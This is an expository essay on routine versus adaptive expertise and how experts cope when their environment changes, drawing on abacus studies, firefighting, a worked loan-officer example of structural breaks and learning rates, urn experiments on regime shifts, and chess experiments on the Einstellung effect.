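# Routine and adaptive expertise when the environment changes

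## Two kinds of expert and what it means for conditions to change

Routine expertise is fast, accurate performance on familiar kinds of problem, using practised procedures. Adaptive expertise is the ability to understand why procedures work and to change or invent them when a problem is new. *Two Courses of Expertise* (Hatano and Inagaki, 1984) illustrates the difference with a farmer who has raised rice or corn for years in open fields and an amateur gardener who has repeatedly grown African violets in a greenhouse with automatic temperature and humidity control. Both are experts if judged by their plants. If the weather became unusual and the greenhouse controls failed, the farmer could work out what to try, having seen how crops respond to wet and dry years. The gardener knows the steps, but not what the flowers need or what the fertiliser contains, and would have little to go on except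 trial and error.

Hatano and Inagaki offered the two growers as plausible cases and tested neither, but they did give a criterion for telling such people apart. Someone performs a skill with understanding if they can explain why it works or, failing that, if they can tell a sensible variation from a bad one or adjust the skill when circumstances change. This understanding rests on what Hatano and Inagaki called conceptual knowledge, a mental model of the thing itself that is good enough to simulate an untried step and predict what it would do.

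Later authors have used the term "adaptive expertise" more broadly. Grotzer, Forshaw and Gonzalez, in *Developing Adaptive Expertise for Navigating New Terrain*, apply it to people who enter a new field, such as a die-caster who loses his job and must learn computer-controlled machining. Hatano and Inagaki's farmer keeps farming while the conditions around him change.

### The abacus operators

Much of the evidence on routine expertise came from the abacus, a frame of sliding beads for calculation. Practised operators stop needing the frame and move imagined beads instead. Hatano (1988) subtitled *Becoming an Expert in Mental Abacus Operation* "a case of routine expertise". According to Hatano and Inagaki, experts calculated in their heads as accurately as on the instrument and often faster. The very best could repeat a string of 15 digits forwards or backwards, about twice what most people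 manage, but their span for letters of the alphabet or the names of fruit was an ordinary seven or so. Visual and spatial distractions disrupted their memory for digits, as one would expect if they were picturing beads and had no better memory in general. In a later three-year randomised trial with 204 schoolchildren, David Barner and colleagues similarly found that training on the mental abacus improved arithmetic but not basic capacities such as working memory.

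Hatano and a colleague studied whether abacus practice brought understanding to third-graders who took lessons after school. The children became faster and more accurate at written addition and subtraction, and they used wrong methods less often, but their grasp of why one carries or borrows a digit did not improve. They had got better at the parts that abacus and written arithmetic share, such as adding single digits.

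Routine practice can still help with new material. Experienced readers of Japanese could quickly infer the meaning of unfamiliar compound words from their characters, because they had combined characters that way so often. The finding about carrying and borrowing concerns schoolchildren, and Hatano and Inagaki reported no experiment in which master abacus operators failed at an altered task. The abacus work is therefore good evidence that great skill can be narrow, but weaker evidence about what happens to that skill when the task changes.

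Hatano and Inagaki suggested three factors that influence which kind of expert a learner becomes, though they called the evidence "scanty". The first is variation in the material. Farm fields differ from year to year, and a recipe that asks for two medium onions leaves the cook to decide what medium means. Making small adjustments lets people see what each step does. A greenhouse removes the need for them, and so does a recipe that specifies a cup and a half of onion from a food processor at setting 2. Second, they thought that people experiment when little depends on the result and stick to the standard method when a reward depends on it. In one of their studies, college students who expected an evaluation of their translation of a letter spent longer with the dictionary than other students did, but did less with the expressions whose meaning they had to infer. That experiment measured caution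 on a single task, not how expertise develops over time. The third factor is whether the people around the learner value asking why or value prompt results. A list that the pair drew up in 1992, which Hatano, Ericsson and Hoffman summarise in an encyclopedia entry on expertise, adds frequent discussion and argument with others.

### When intuition deserves trust

Routine experts are usually right as long as conditions stay the same. In a long collaboration, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had expected to disagree, examined how far to trust this kind of practised judgement. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders, who under pressure usually think of a single plan, imagine carrying it out, and act on it if it seems to work. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, treat intuition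 as recognition. A cue (a sign in the situation) prompts the expert to recall something stored in memory, which supplies the answer.

An intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must contain cues that reliably predict what happens next, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions, and some can spot a dangerous infection before the blood test turns positive. People who pick individual stocks lack reliable cues, because any public sign that a price will rise would already be reflected in the price. Cues can be reliable without being certain, as in poker, where good bets pay off over many hands. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, because a baseless one feels the same. *Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick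 and Feiler, describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

Both conditions concern the past, however. Kahneman and Klein define a favourable environment by its "stable relationships" between cues and events, but relationships that have held for thirty years may not hold in the next. An expert's habits can therefore become obsolete. Kahneman and Klein raise the same problem for algorithms, which they recommend only where changing conditions are unlikely to make them obsolete.

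This account is also in some tension with Hatano and Inagaki's. Regular cues help people develop accurate intuition, and an earlier review that Kahneman and Klein cite found that experts do better with material that doesn't change. But Hatano and Inagaki would expect very regular material to produce routine experts. So the best places to acquire a trustworthy intuition may be poor places to learn what to do when it stops working. This doesn't apply to every setting with dependable cues, since farming and poker also offer plenty of variety.

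Firefighting is one of Kahneman and Klein's main examples of a favourable environment, but its conditions changed after holding for decades. For *Analysis of Changing Residential Fire Dynamics*, Stephen Kerber (2012) furnished six living rooms, three with modern synthetic sofas and three with older cotton ones. He lit each sofa with a candle and timed the fire to flashover, the point at which it takes over the whole room. The modern rooms reached flashover in 3 minutes 40 seconds, 4 minutes 45 seconds and 3 minutes 20 seconds. Two of the older rooms took 29 and a half minutes and just over 34. The third had not reached flashover when the researchers put the fire out after half an hour.

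Kerber points out that the contents of homes had changed, though the physics of fire had not. In an earlier test that Kerber cites, a cotton armchair and a foam armchair gave off nearly the same total heat, 425 and 419 megajoules. But the foam chair's peak heat output was more than five times as high, and it came after 260 seconds, compared with 910 for the cotton chair.

A burning sofa that once left a commander plenty of time to work inside now leaves very little. Familiar actions also have different effects. Fires in well-sealed modern houses run short of air, so opening a door or window can bring on flashover. FireRescue1's *Firefighting tactics to beat 21st century fires* says that the standard attack on a house fire, in which the crew forces entry and sets up a fan, worked in years past but is now potentially lethal. Feedback became harder to interpret as well, because old and new furniture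 can burn on the same street and a tactic that worked last week may fail today. Kerber adds that American firefighters spend less than 1% of their training on how fire behaves. In Hatano and Inagaki's terms, they learn the procedure with little of the reason for it. Kerber's experiments show that the old signs had become misleading, but they timed fires in rooms and did not test whether veterans misread those signs more often than recruits did.

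### Three changes for a loan officer

A regime is a period in which the signs an expert sees keep the same relation to the outcomes that follow. A structural break is a lasting change in that relation, or in the rate of a trend, that makes earlier data misleading about later outcomes. Many upheavals feel like structural breaks but do not cause a lasting change of this kind.

A loan officer who has spent twenty years judging which applicants will repay moves from a branch where 90% of applicants have a salary to one in a fishing town where only half do. (Kahneman and Klein would give this job to an algorithm, because defaults are rare and hard to learn from. The example is meant to distinguish kinds of change, and its figures are invented.) At both branches, 2% of salaried borrowers and 8% of self-employed ones default. Overall defaults nearly double, from 2.6% to 5%, but the regime is intact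 because every cue still indicates the same risk. The officer lacks practice with boat owners. Understanding helps here, since an officer who knows that a salary matters because instalments fall due every month can ask about savings for the winter. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a similar position, who faced a skyscraper fire with unexpected damage to the heat shielding and had had no opportunity to learn about such a situation.

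Suppose instead that the officer stays at the old branch and sees the same sort of applicants. Those with ten years' service at the town's main employer used to default at a rate of 2%. The employer then loses its biggest customer and starts to cut jobs, and applicants with the same ten years' service now default at a rate of 10%. This is a structural break. Kahneman and Klein count the ability to notice an anomaly among the marks of real expertise, but nothing on these application forms looks abnormal.

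Machine learning researchers face the same problem when predictive models become outdated. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) separates a change in p(X), the mix of cases the forecaster sees, from a change in p(y|X), the chance of each outcome y given what the forecaster sees. One can detect a change in the mix before any outcomes are known, but detecting a change in the relation typically requires outcomes, and loans go bad months or years after approval. In the meantime, the officer keeps approving loans as confidently as ever, because the results coming in are from loans approved under the old conditions.

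The rate of a trend can also change, and this break is easy to miss because the officer already expects movement. Suppose house prices have risen 4% a year for the officer's whole career. Lending 95% of a house's price, with no principal repaid for some years, has been safe enough because after five years the debt is only 78% of the house's value. Then growth slows to 1%. After a year the debt is 94% of the value instead of the 91% the officer expected, a gap few people would worry about. But the gap widens every year, even though prices are still rising, and after five years the debt is 90% of the value instead of the expected 78%.

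Changes also differ in how they arrive. A change is sudden if, for example, the employer shuts overnight. In a gradual change, as the machine-learning literature uses the word, cases from the old and new regimes appear together for a while, as on the street with both kinds of sofa. An incremental change moves slowly from one state to the other without this mixing. Sometimes an old regime returns. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) gives the seasons as an example, and *Evaluation for Regression Analyses on Evolving Data Streams* (2025) notes that the return can be sudden or slow. If high interest rates come back after twenty years, they may be new to a young loan officer but familiar to an older one. It would then be a mistake to discard everything learned before the latest change.

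### A larger loss or a lower level

People who argue that experience becomes a handicap when the world changes may mean that experts lose more accuracy than novices, or that they become less accurate than novices. Suppose our officer and a trainee each judge 100 loan files before the break and another 100 after it. The officer's correct judgments fall from 85 to 65, and the trainee's from 60 to 55. The officer has lost 20 points to the trainee's 5, but is still the better judge by 10. If the officer had dropped to 50 instead, the bank would do better to ask the trainee.

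The evidence therefore needs to show both whether the expert loses more skill than a beginner and whether the expert ends up performing worse than the beginner. An expert who starts ahead and ends up behind must have lost more, but it is also possible to lose more and still stay ahead. A larger loss is partly to be expected, because the trainee never had much skill to lose. It still shows that some of the officer's skill depended on the old regime, which is a reason to have less confidence in the officer's judgement and perhaps to retrain them. It is a reason to prefer the trainee's judgement only if the officer ends up performing worse than the trainee.

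Losing useful cues is not enough to make an expert perform worse than a beginner. If long service no longer predicted anything, the officer would be guessing on that point, as the trainee already was. To do worse than the trainee, the officer has to follow a cue that is now misleading, overlook something the trainee notices, or learn the new relation more slowly. If the cause is slower learning, the timing of the test matters. An officer who trails the trainee a month after the change may be ahead again within the year, and a single test would show only one of these results.

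## How much past experience to keep when the world may have changed

Experience can slow people's learning even when they are not stubborn, because each new case is a small part of a long record. Suppose the loan officer has seen 200 cases and the trainee 20, and both rely on a cue that has been right in 90% of each person's cases. (These figures are invented too, and both people learn at once how each loan turns out, which no real lender does.) A structural break then lowers the cue's accuracy to 40%, so they would now do better to predict the opposite of what it suggests.

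Both estimate the cue's accuracy by averaging all the cases they have seen, weighting each equally. The officer starts with 180 successes in 200 cases. After n new cases, the officer can expect 180 + 0.4n successes in 200 + n cases, and this fraction drops below one half only when n exceeds 800. The trainee starts with 18 successes in 20 cases and needs just over 80 new ones. For about 700 cases in between, the trainee distrusts the cue while the officer still follows it and is wrong 60% of the time. An expert can therefore perform worse than a beginner who reasons the same way.

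Equal weighting is a sensible way to use the data if the regime never changes. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, which models how people come to trust or distrust an automated adviser, includes a rule of this kind and calls it a "static-environment" model, since it assumes a single true reliability that stays put. The same work sets a different rule beside it, the delta rule:

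new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The learning rate, α, is the weight a new observation gets relative to everything learned before. With α at 0.1, one failure lowers an estimate from 0.90 to 0.81. Someone who averages all cases equally also has a learning rate, but it shrinks as the record grows. The trainee, with 20 past cases, gives the next one a weight of 1/21, while the officer, with 200, gives it 1/201.

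With a fixed learning rate, each new case reduces the weight of all earlier cases by a tenth. After n cases in the new regime, the expected estimate is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 16th case. The officer and the trainee reach this point after the same number of cases, because the length of the record no longer matters.

| New cases since the break | Expected estimate, 200 old cases, equal weights | Expected estimate, 20 old cases, equal weights | Expected estimate, learning rate of 0.1 |
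|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 88% | 73% | 57% |
| 20 | 85% | 65% | 46% |
| 50 | 80% | 54% | 40% |
| 100 | 73% | 48% | 40% |
| 800 | 50% | 41% | 40% |

Forgetting old cases quickly makes an estimate less precise when nothing has changed. At 90% accuracy, a single outcome has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The average of 200 cases has a variance of 0.09/200, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.02. Under the delta rule, the variance of the estimate settles at 0.09 × α/(2 − α), where α is the learning rate. For a learning rate of 0.1, that is 0.09/19, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.07. The officer who adopts this rule has an estimate only as precise as an average of 19 cases instead of 200, and it will vary by several percentage points by chance.

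Any fixed learning rate that adjusts faster after a change also reacts more strongly to chance failures. Raising the rate to 0.3 would cut the wait after the break from 16 cases to 5, but two failures in a row would then lower an estimate of 90% to 44%. Even when nothing has changed, the first such pair occurs after about 110 cases on average.

### Working out whether a break has happened

A person can also use Bayesian reasoning to compare how well the two regimes explain recent results. After each result, they multiply the odds of a break by the result's probability in the new regime divided by its probability in the old one. A failure has a probability of 0.6 in the new regime and 0.1 in the old one, so each failure multiplies the odds by 6. A success has a probability of 0.4 in the new regime and 0.9 in the old one, so each success multiplies the odds by about 0.44.

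Suppose the odds of a break were 1 to 99 before three failures in a row. Each failure multiplies the odds by 6, so three multiply them by 216. The odds are then 216 to 99, a 69% chance that the regime has changed. If the odds had started at 1 to 999, the chance would be only 18% after three failures and 56% after a fourth.

This way of reasoning responds to a run of failures differently from the delta rule. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, the chance of a break rises from 1% to 6% after one failure, 27% after two and 69% after three. The officer estimates the cue's accuracy on the next case by averaging the two regimes, weighted by their probabilities. That estimate drops by about 2 percentage points after the first failure, 10 after the second and 21 after the third. Under the delta rule with a fixed learning rate of 0.1, the drops shrink instead, from 9 points to 8 to 7. So the Bayesian officer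 can nearly ignore an isolated failure and still adjust quickly after several in a row. One success after the three failures would lower the chance of a break from 69% to 49%.

The calculation assumes that any break came just before the run and that accuracy in the new regime is known to be 40%. The assumption about timing matters little. If the old regime was certainly intact before the run but had a 1% chance of ending before each of the three failures, the chance of a break rises from 69% to 73%. The assumption about accuracy can matter much more, because mild breaks are hard to detect from results. If accuracy fell only from 90% to 80%, each failure would be twice as likely as before, and three in a row would raise the chance of a break from 1% to only about 7%.

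The officer who says 69% and the one who says 18% disagree mostly about the hazard rate, the chance per case or per period that the regime changes. Both have seen the same failures and reasoned correctly from different starting odds. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* gives the best rule for when a source of evidence can switch back and forth between two states at a fixed hazard rate. The rule first weakens the old belief to allow for a switch since the last observation, then adds the new evidence. Someone who is 95% sure of the current state, with a hazard rate of 10%, should be only 86% sure before looking again (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). With a hazard rate of 1%, they can stay 94% sure. At 50%, the old belief is useless because the state is as likely to have switched as not.

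A long quiet record is weaker evidence about the hazard rate than it seems. If breaks came at a rate of one per thousand cases, an officer would have an 82% chance of seeing none in 200 cases. At one per hundred, the chance would still be 13%. The officer's record therefore favours the lower rate by about six to one, which is not nearly enough to settle whether three failures should mean 18% or 69%. A risk model fitted only to calm years has the same weakness.

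### When people react too little and when too much

In the late 1970s Schwinn, then the dominant American bicycle maker, thought the mountain bike was a fad and was slow to build one. A decade later Xerox committed substantial resources to an X-ray method of making semiconductors. It expected the industry to follow, which didn't happen. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, mention both companies but warn against reading much into such stories, because nobody can say how strong the evidence was at the time. They therefore built a task in which the right answer could be calculated.

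Massey and Wu used a computer to show students at the University of Chicago a series of red and blue balls. Every round began with an urn that held mostly red balls. Before each draw the computer could switch to a mostly blue urn, which it then used for the rest of the round. In some pairs of urns, each urn held 60% of one colour and 40% of the other, so a single ball was weak evidence of which urn was in use. In others the split was 90 to 10. The hazard rate, or the chance of a switch before each draw, ranged from about 2% to 20%. The researchers told the students all these figures, which real decision makers seldom have.

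In one of the three experiments, 50 students earned nine cents each time they correctly predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have started predicting blue once the chance that the ball would come from the mostly blue urn passed 50%. When switches were common and the urns very different, they waited, on average, until that chance was 90%. When switches were rare and the urns nearly alike, they started, on average, when it was only 11%.

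Massey and Wu call the cause "system neglect". People respond mainly to the balls they see, and too little to how informative a ball is or how often the urn changes. They therefore behave too similarly in all conditions, reacting too little where a blue ball is strong evidence of a change and too much where it is weak evidence.

A second experiment, with 32 undergraduates, isolated this neglect by matching series of draws that looked different but implied the same probability of a change. For example, the chance that the urn has changed is about 41% after three red balls followed by three blue ones, if the urns are 60–40 and the hazard rate is 5%. It is also about 41% after red, red, blue, red, blue, red, if the urns are 80–20 and the hazard rate is 15%, although only the first series looks like a change. In these matched cases, the students tended to overestimate the chance when the urns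 were similar and switches rare, and to underestimate it when the urns were different and switches common. Most comparisons went in the predicted direction for 29 of the 32.

Whether students reacted too little or too much differed with the kind of answer they gave, so the results do not show that people are generally too slow or too quick to accept change. When 40 other students stated a probability after every ball, they adjusted it too little in 11 of the 12 conditions. In the least stable condition with the clearest evidence, a blue ball typically raised their estimate by 12 percentage points when it should have raised it by 23. In the most stable condition with the weakest evidence, it raised their estimate by 2 points when it should have raised it by 6. The shortfall in points was larger in the unstable condition, as Massey and Wu expected, but these students did not overreact in the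 stable condition. Those who predicted colours changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have. Massey and Wu suggest that people who state probabilities adjust too little from their previous answer, while a choice between red and blue does not allow small adjustments.

In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, Wang, Wu and Wu (2026) repeated the probability task with 30 people in a brain scanner and found the same pattern. On average, participants treated a 1% chance of a switch as if it were 3.7% and a 10% chance as if it were 6.5%, so a tenfold difference in the hazard rate shrank to less than twofold. People who misjudged the hazard rate more did not tend to misjudge the strength of the evidence more, so these appear to be separate weaknesses.

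For an expert who works with reliable cues, each failure of a cue is strong evidence that the environment has changed, like a blue ball when the urns are very different. If the environment also changes fairly often, the expert faces the conditions in which the students were slowest. Applying that result to experts is a guess, because the students had no habits to overcome. Practice within the task did not help the students much, though. In the probability experiment, they were told after each of 18 rounds whether and when the urn had changed, and nearly all their improvement came in the first few rounds.

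### Whether people learn faster in an unstable world

The urn experiments gave participants the hazard rate, but outside the laboratory people have to learn it from events. Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, tested whether they can. Eighteen people repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct each time. For 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. For another 170, the probabilities switched between 80% blue and 80% green every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants did the unstable phase first, and nobody told any of them that there were two phases.

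Behrens and colleagues fitted the delta rule to each person's choices and found higher learning rates in the unstable phase, whichever phase came first. The average rates were close to those of a Bayesian model that estimated volatility (how fast the odds were changing) from the outcomes. The model also shows how one change can prepare a learner for the next. After 120 stable trials, it gave a high probability to continued stability. Fifteen trials after the odds reversed, the probability was split between a real change and a run of bad luck. After another 25, the model's estimate of the odds had settled at the new values, but its estimate of volatility stayed higher, so it would respond faster to another reversal.

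In *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, people's average learning rate was 0.39 with no volatility, 0.55 with low volatility and 0.75 with high volatility. They forgot past outcomes far faster than our officer with a learning rate of 0.1. Even with no volatility, the latest outcome made up nearly two-fifths of their new estimate. In *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities*, 96 people estimated a changing probability, which is close to the problem of the failing cue. They adjusted their learning rates after a change, and their estimates correlated at 0.80 with the best possible ones.

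*Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* calls earlier evidence on how volatility affects learning rates "equivocal", because some studies found lower rates in more volatile conditions. People also have trouble telling volatility from noise. If a borrower's risk has changed, recent outcomes deserve more weight, but if outcomes have become more erratic around the same risk, each deserves less. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, people raised their learning rates when volatility rose, as they should. But when volatility was low, they also raised their learning rates in response to more noise, partly treating it as change, although they should have lowered them.

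Taken with the urn experiments, this suggests that people adjust to instability, but too coarsely. The two findings are compatible, since a person can raise their learning rate in a volatile phase and still raise it less than they should. Neither line of work studied people who had spent twenty years in one regime. Behrens and colleagues' participants had at most 120 stable trials behind them, on a task that was new to them and that they had no theory about. If experts weight all their past cases equally, a long record could make them very slow to adjust, but we can't tell from these experiments whether they do.

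### What to keep after a break

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that discarding all data from before a break can make forecasts worse. Old data bias an estimate toward the old regime, but they also reduce its variance by making it less dependent on luck. Both effects matter to forecasters who want the smallest average squared error, because that error is the square of the bias plus the variance, plus any randomness in the outcome that nobody can remove.

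The officer's cue can illustrate the result. Suppose 20 cases have come in since the break, and the officer knows exactly when it happened. The table gives the typical error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, if the officer adds no old cases, the last 10 or all 200. (It is the square root of the average squared error.)

| Accuracy after the break (90% before) | 20 new cases only | With 10 old cases | With 200 old cases |
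|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 8.0 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| 75% | 9.7 | 8.8 | 13.8 |
| 40% | 11.0 | 18.5 | 45.5 |

After the small break, the officer should keep all the old cases. They are slightly misleading, but with only 20 new cases, chance could distort an estimate more than the old cases would. If accuracy drops to 75%, a handful of old cases still helps, but using the full record does harm. If it falls to 40%, old cases are nearly worthless.

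Pesaran and Timmermann prove the general version for regression models, which predict an outcome from several measured quantities. It is better to keep a larger share of old data when the break is small, when few observations have come in since, and when outcomes have become noisier since the break. In the last case, the old observations are more precise than the new ones, which can make up for some bias. The proofs rely on simplifying assumptions about the predictors that often do not hold in practice. They also assume that no further break occurs during the forecast period.

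They also assume that the forecaster knows when the break came and how large it was. To test forecasting methods without that knowledge, Pesaran and Timmermann simulated thousands of data series with breaks of various sizes and dates. One method estimated the date and size of the break, then used both to calculate how much old data to keep. It generally did slightly worse than estimating the date and dropping everything earlier, because errors in the two estimates made the calculation less accurate. When large breaks came three-quarters of the way through a series of 100 observations, the standard test dated them to observation 62 on average instead of 75. Tests for a break in the pace of AI progress have a similar problem if the suspected break is recent. In the simulations, dating a late break too early did limited harm, because so few observations followed it that some older ones were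 worth keeping anyway.

After a large break in the relation between predictors and outcomes, estimating when it happened and discarding the earlier data worked well. After a smaller break, it was better to fit the same model to many stretches of data of different lengths and average the forecasts, without estimating a date. If no break had occurred, however, averaging made forecasts 2% or 3% less accurate than using the full record.

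People may do something similar. Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2013) showed in *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* that a mixture of a few delta rules with different learning rates, run side by side, can come close to full Bayesian reasoning about breaks. A small number of rules also matched how people performed on a prediction task, though a correction by Wilson, Nassar and colleagues (2018) changed some of the detailed results. The officer could likewise keep two running averages for the cue. Ten cases after the fall to 40%, the expected value would be 88% for the average of the whole record and 57% for the one with a learning rate of 0.1. That gap would be a good reason to check what has happened at the town's main employer, long before the full record shows a problem.

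## What experiments show when experts meet problems their habits do not fit

In 1942 the American psychologist Abraham Luchins published an experiment in which a few minutes of practice made people worse at an easy problem. He asked volunteers to measure out 100 units of water using three jugs that held 21, 127 and 3 units. They could do this by filling the largest jug, then pouring from it to fill the 21-unit jug once and the 3-unit jug twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). After several problems with the same kind of solution, the volunteers had to measure out 20 units using jugs of 23, 49 and 3. Many used the same method again (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), when they could simply have filled the 23-unit jug and poured off 3. Merim Bilalić and Peter McLeod work through these sums in their Scientific American article *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*.

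After practice problems that used a longer method, more than 80% of Luchins's volunteers missed a shorter one. He then gave them a problem that only the shorter method could solve, and 64% failed it, compared with 5% of a control group that had skipped the practice problems. Psychologists call it the set effect (*Einstellung* in German) when people fail to find a better solution because a familiar one comes to mind first.

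The practised volunteers did far worse than unpractised ones on the same problem, so the practice had hurt their performance. But they were not experts. They had learned one method from five practice problems and had so far had every reason to think it was the right one. Someone with twenty years in a field has usually seen a favourite method fail and knows several others. Psychologists studied chess players to find out whether that experience helps.

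### Chess masters who miss a shorter win

Chess players have ratings based on their results against each other, so researchers can measure how much a distraction reduces their skill. Pertti Saariluoma published early studies of this kind in 1990. In one, 12 players solved four problems using smothered mate, a well-known finish in which White gives up the queen to lure a black piece onto the king's escape square. The next problem allowed smothered mate but also two shorter wins, and ten of the 12 players saw neither. They then practised one of the two. When the same position came back, they found the win they had practised but still missed the other.

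In another of Saariluoma's experiments, six players looked at positions that had a familiar good solution and a less familiar but better one. They gave the better solution in only 11% of their answers. A matched group saw similar positions in which moving one piece had ruled out the familiar solution, and they found the better one 69% of the time.

Few of Saariluoma's players were near master strength, and he had asked them to find checkmate as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to look again. In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) recruited 34 stronger players, from Candidate Masters to grandmasters. They showed each player a position with a five-move smothered mate and a less familiar three-move mate, and asked for the shortest win, with no time limit. Anyone who missed the three-move mate then saw the same position with one black bishop moved, which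 ruled out the smothered mate but left the three-move mate. Another 24 players, from average to good club standard, saw only this second version.

| Level | Average rating | Players | Found the three-move mate with smothered mate available | Found it with smothered mate ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 2554 | 6 | 100% | – |
| International Master | 2443 | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 2305 | 11 | 18% | 100% |
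| Candidate Master | 2129 | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 1895 | 8 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 1677 | 8 | – | 13% |
| Class C | 1506 | 8 | – | 0% |

When the familiar smothered mate was available, International Masters did about as well as Class A players did when it was not. Masters likewise matched Class B players, and Candidate Masters matched Class C players. The familiar solution therefore lowered the experts' performance by about 600 chess rating points, or three standard deviations. Under the rating formula, a player rated 600 points below an opponent can expect to score about 3% of the possible points.

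The groups were small (the 50% is three players out of six), and two scores of zero would also fit a drop of more than three standard deviations. But a second experiment, with 36 new experts and four other problems, gave a similar figure. The players had five minutes to find the best move, as they would in a game. Grandmasters and International Masters found it 92% of the time, masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. When the familiar move was ruled out, the three classes of club player found the best move 91%, 66% and 47% of the time. Every expert found the best move on a fifth, easier problem, so a familiar solution did not keep them from finding a better one when it was easy enough to see.

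Club players would not have done better than the experts on the same position. The comparison is between experts who faced a distraction and club players who did not. When Bilalić and colleagues showed the first position, with smothered mate available, to some players below Candidate Master, all of them failed too. Candidate Masters went from 100% to zero, while an average club player could not find the three-move mate in either version and so could not do worse. In the terms used for the loan officer, ordinary experts had a larger loss but did not fall to a lower level.

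Everyone noticed smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. The experts who failed searched for about as long as those who succeeded. International Masters and masters who found the three-move mate typically needed another 9 or 10 seconds, and those who missed it searched for 8 or 9 before settling for smothered mate. Players also underestimated the effect. Twelve experts who had seen both solutions predicted that 74% of masters and 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one, but the true figures were 18% and zero.

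### Why the strongest players did better

In the second experiment, grandmasters and International Masters saw the best move immediately in half of their attempts, while Candidate Masters did so in 9%. The strongest players were also more likely to find the move later if they missed it at first. On the three problems where anyone saw the best move immediately, grandmasters and International Masters later found it in 11 of the 12 attempts where they had first missed it. Masters did so in 13 of 24, and Candidate Masters in 11 of 32.

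A third experiment came closer to testing what experts do when a cue has lost its usual meaning. Bilalić and colleagues gave 12 specialists in one line of play three similar positions. In the first, a standard plan worked. In the second, a bishop stood on a different square, and all 12 players recognised that the plan no longer worked. In the third, the bishop stood on that same square, but a knight had also moved, which made the plan work again. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan, and none of the seven weaker experts did. Most players thought of the plan and then dismissed it, but the best players were also dissatisfied with the alternatives, so they went back to the plan and examined it properly.

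Bilalić and colleagues conclude that "the way to avoid inflexibility is not less expertise but more". Their experiments support this for chess. They also discuss Lewandowsky and Kirsner's study of Australian bushfire fighters, which fits that conclusion. Experts given the same fire in two different settings predicted that it would spread in opposite directions, but one senior expert solved the version that confused everyone else.

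Whether more expertise would help after a structural break is much less clear. Bilalić and colleagues attribute the grandmasters' success largely to what they knew. A grandmaster has seen the rarer winning pattern more often, or has stored it in finer detail, and can therefore recall it within a few seconds even when a more common one comes to mind first. If a field changes in a way nobody has seen before, its best practitioners have no such memory. They may still judge unfamiliar situations better, as the grandmasters did in the third experiment, but that result comes from five people playing a game whose rules had not changed.

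### Where the players were looking

Players who missed the shorter win said they had searched for one. To check, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, recorded the eye movements of experts solving the smothered-mate position. Even while the players believed they were looking for alternatives, they kept looking at the squares that mattered for smothered mate and spent little time on those needed for the three-move win. A second group saw the version without smothered mate. They divided their attention equally at first, then concentrated on the right squares shortly before announcing the solution. When the researchers told the first group what they had missed, one player insisted that it was impossible and this must be a different problem.

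The researchers explain the effect in terms of schemas, which are organised knowledge about a kind of situation and how to deal with it. Familiar features of the position activate a schema, which draws the player's attention to information that fits it, so the player overlooks information that doesn't. The first idea then seems better supported than it is, though the player feels open-minded throughout.

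The distraction can also persist after the familiar solution is removed. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) report in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* that experts who had just failed to find the shorter win took an average of 78 seconds to find it in the version without smothered mate, even though they already knew the position almost exactly. Equally skilled players who had not seen the original position took 37 seconds.

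In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (2013), Heather Sheridan and Eyal Reingold compared 17 experts with 17 novices, who were unrated club players, on the same positions. In one position, a move that resembled a familiar checkmate improved White's game but didn't lead to mate, and there was a better move elsewhere on the board. Eight experts and eight novices chose the familiar move, although the experts chose better moves overall. These sixteen players kept looking at the same corner of the board, while the nine experts who found a better move gradually turned their attention away from it.

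In three other positions the familiar move was a blunder. No expert chose it, and most novices avoided it too. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that players keep looking when they see that a move fails, but get no such warning when it is merely second best. However, in the second experiment by Bilalić and colleagues, one of the familiar moves led to a forced loss, and a quarter of the grandmasters and International Masters still failed to find the best move in that position, perhaps because the problem with the familiar move was harder to see. Outside chess, a habit that no longer fits may go on producing acceptable results for some time. For example, a loan officer gets no warning from recent loans that have not yet had time to go bad.

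### Automatic processing

Practice makes some mental work automatic, meaning that it is fast, takes little effort and is hard to stop once begun. Reading is an example, since it is hard to look at a word in one's own language without reading it. Psychologists disagree about how this happens. In Gordon Logan's instance theory, every solved problem leaves a memory. A new problem starts a race between those memories and a slower general method, and as memories accumulate, a memory becomes more likely to win. The set effect follows from this, because a player who has seen hundreds of smothered mates and only a few examples of the rarer finish will nearly always think of smothered mate first.

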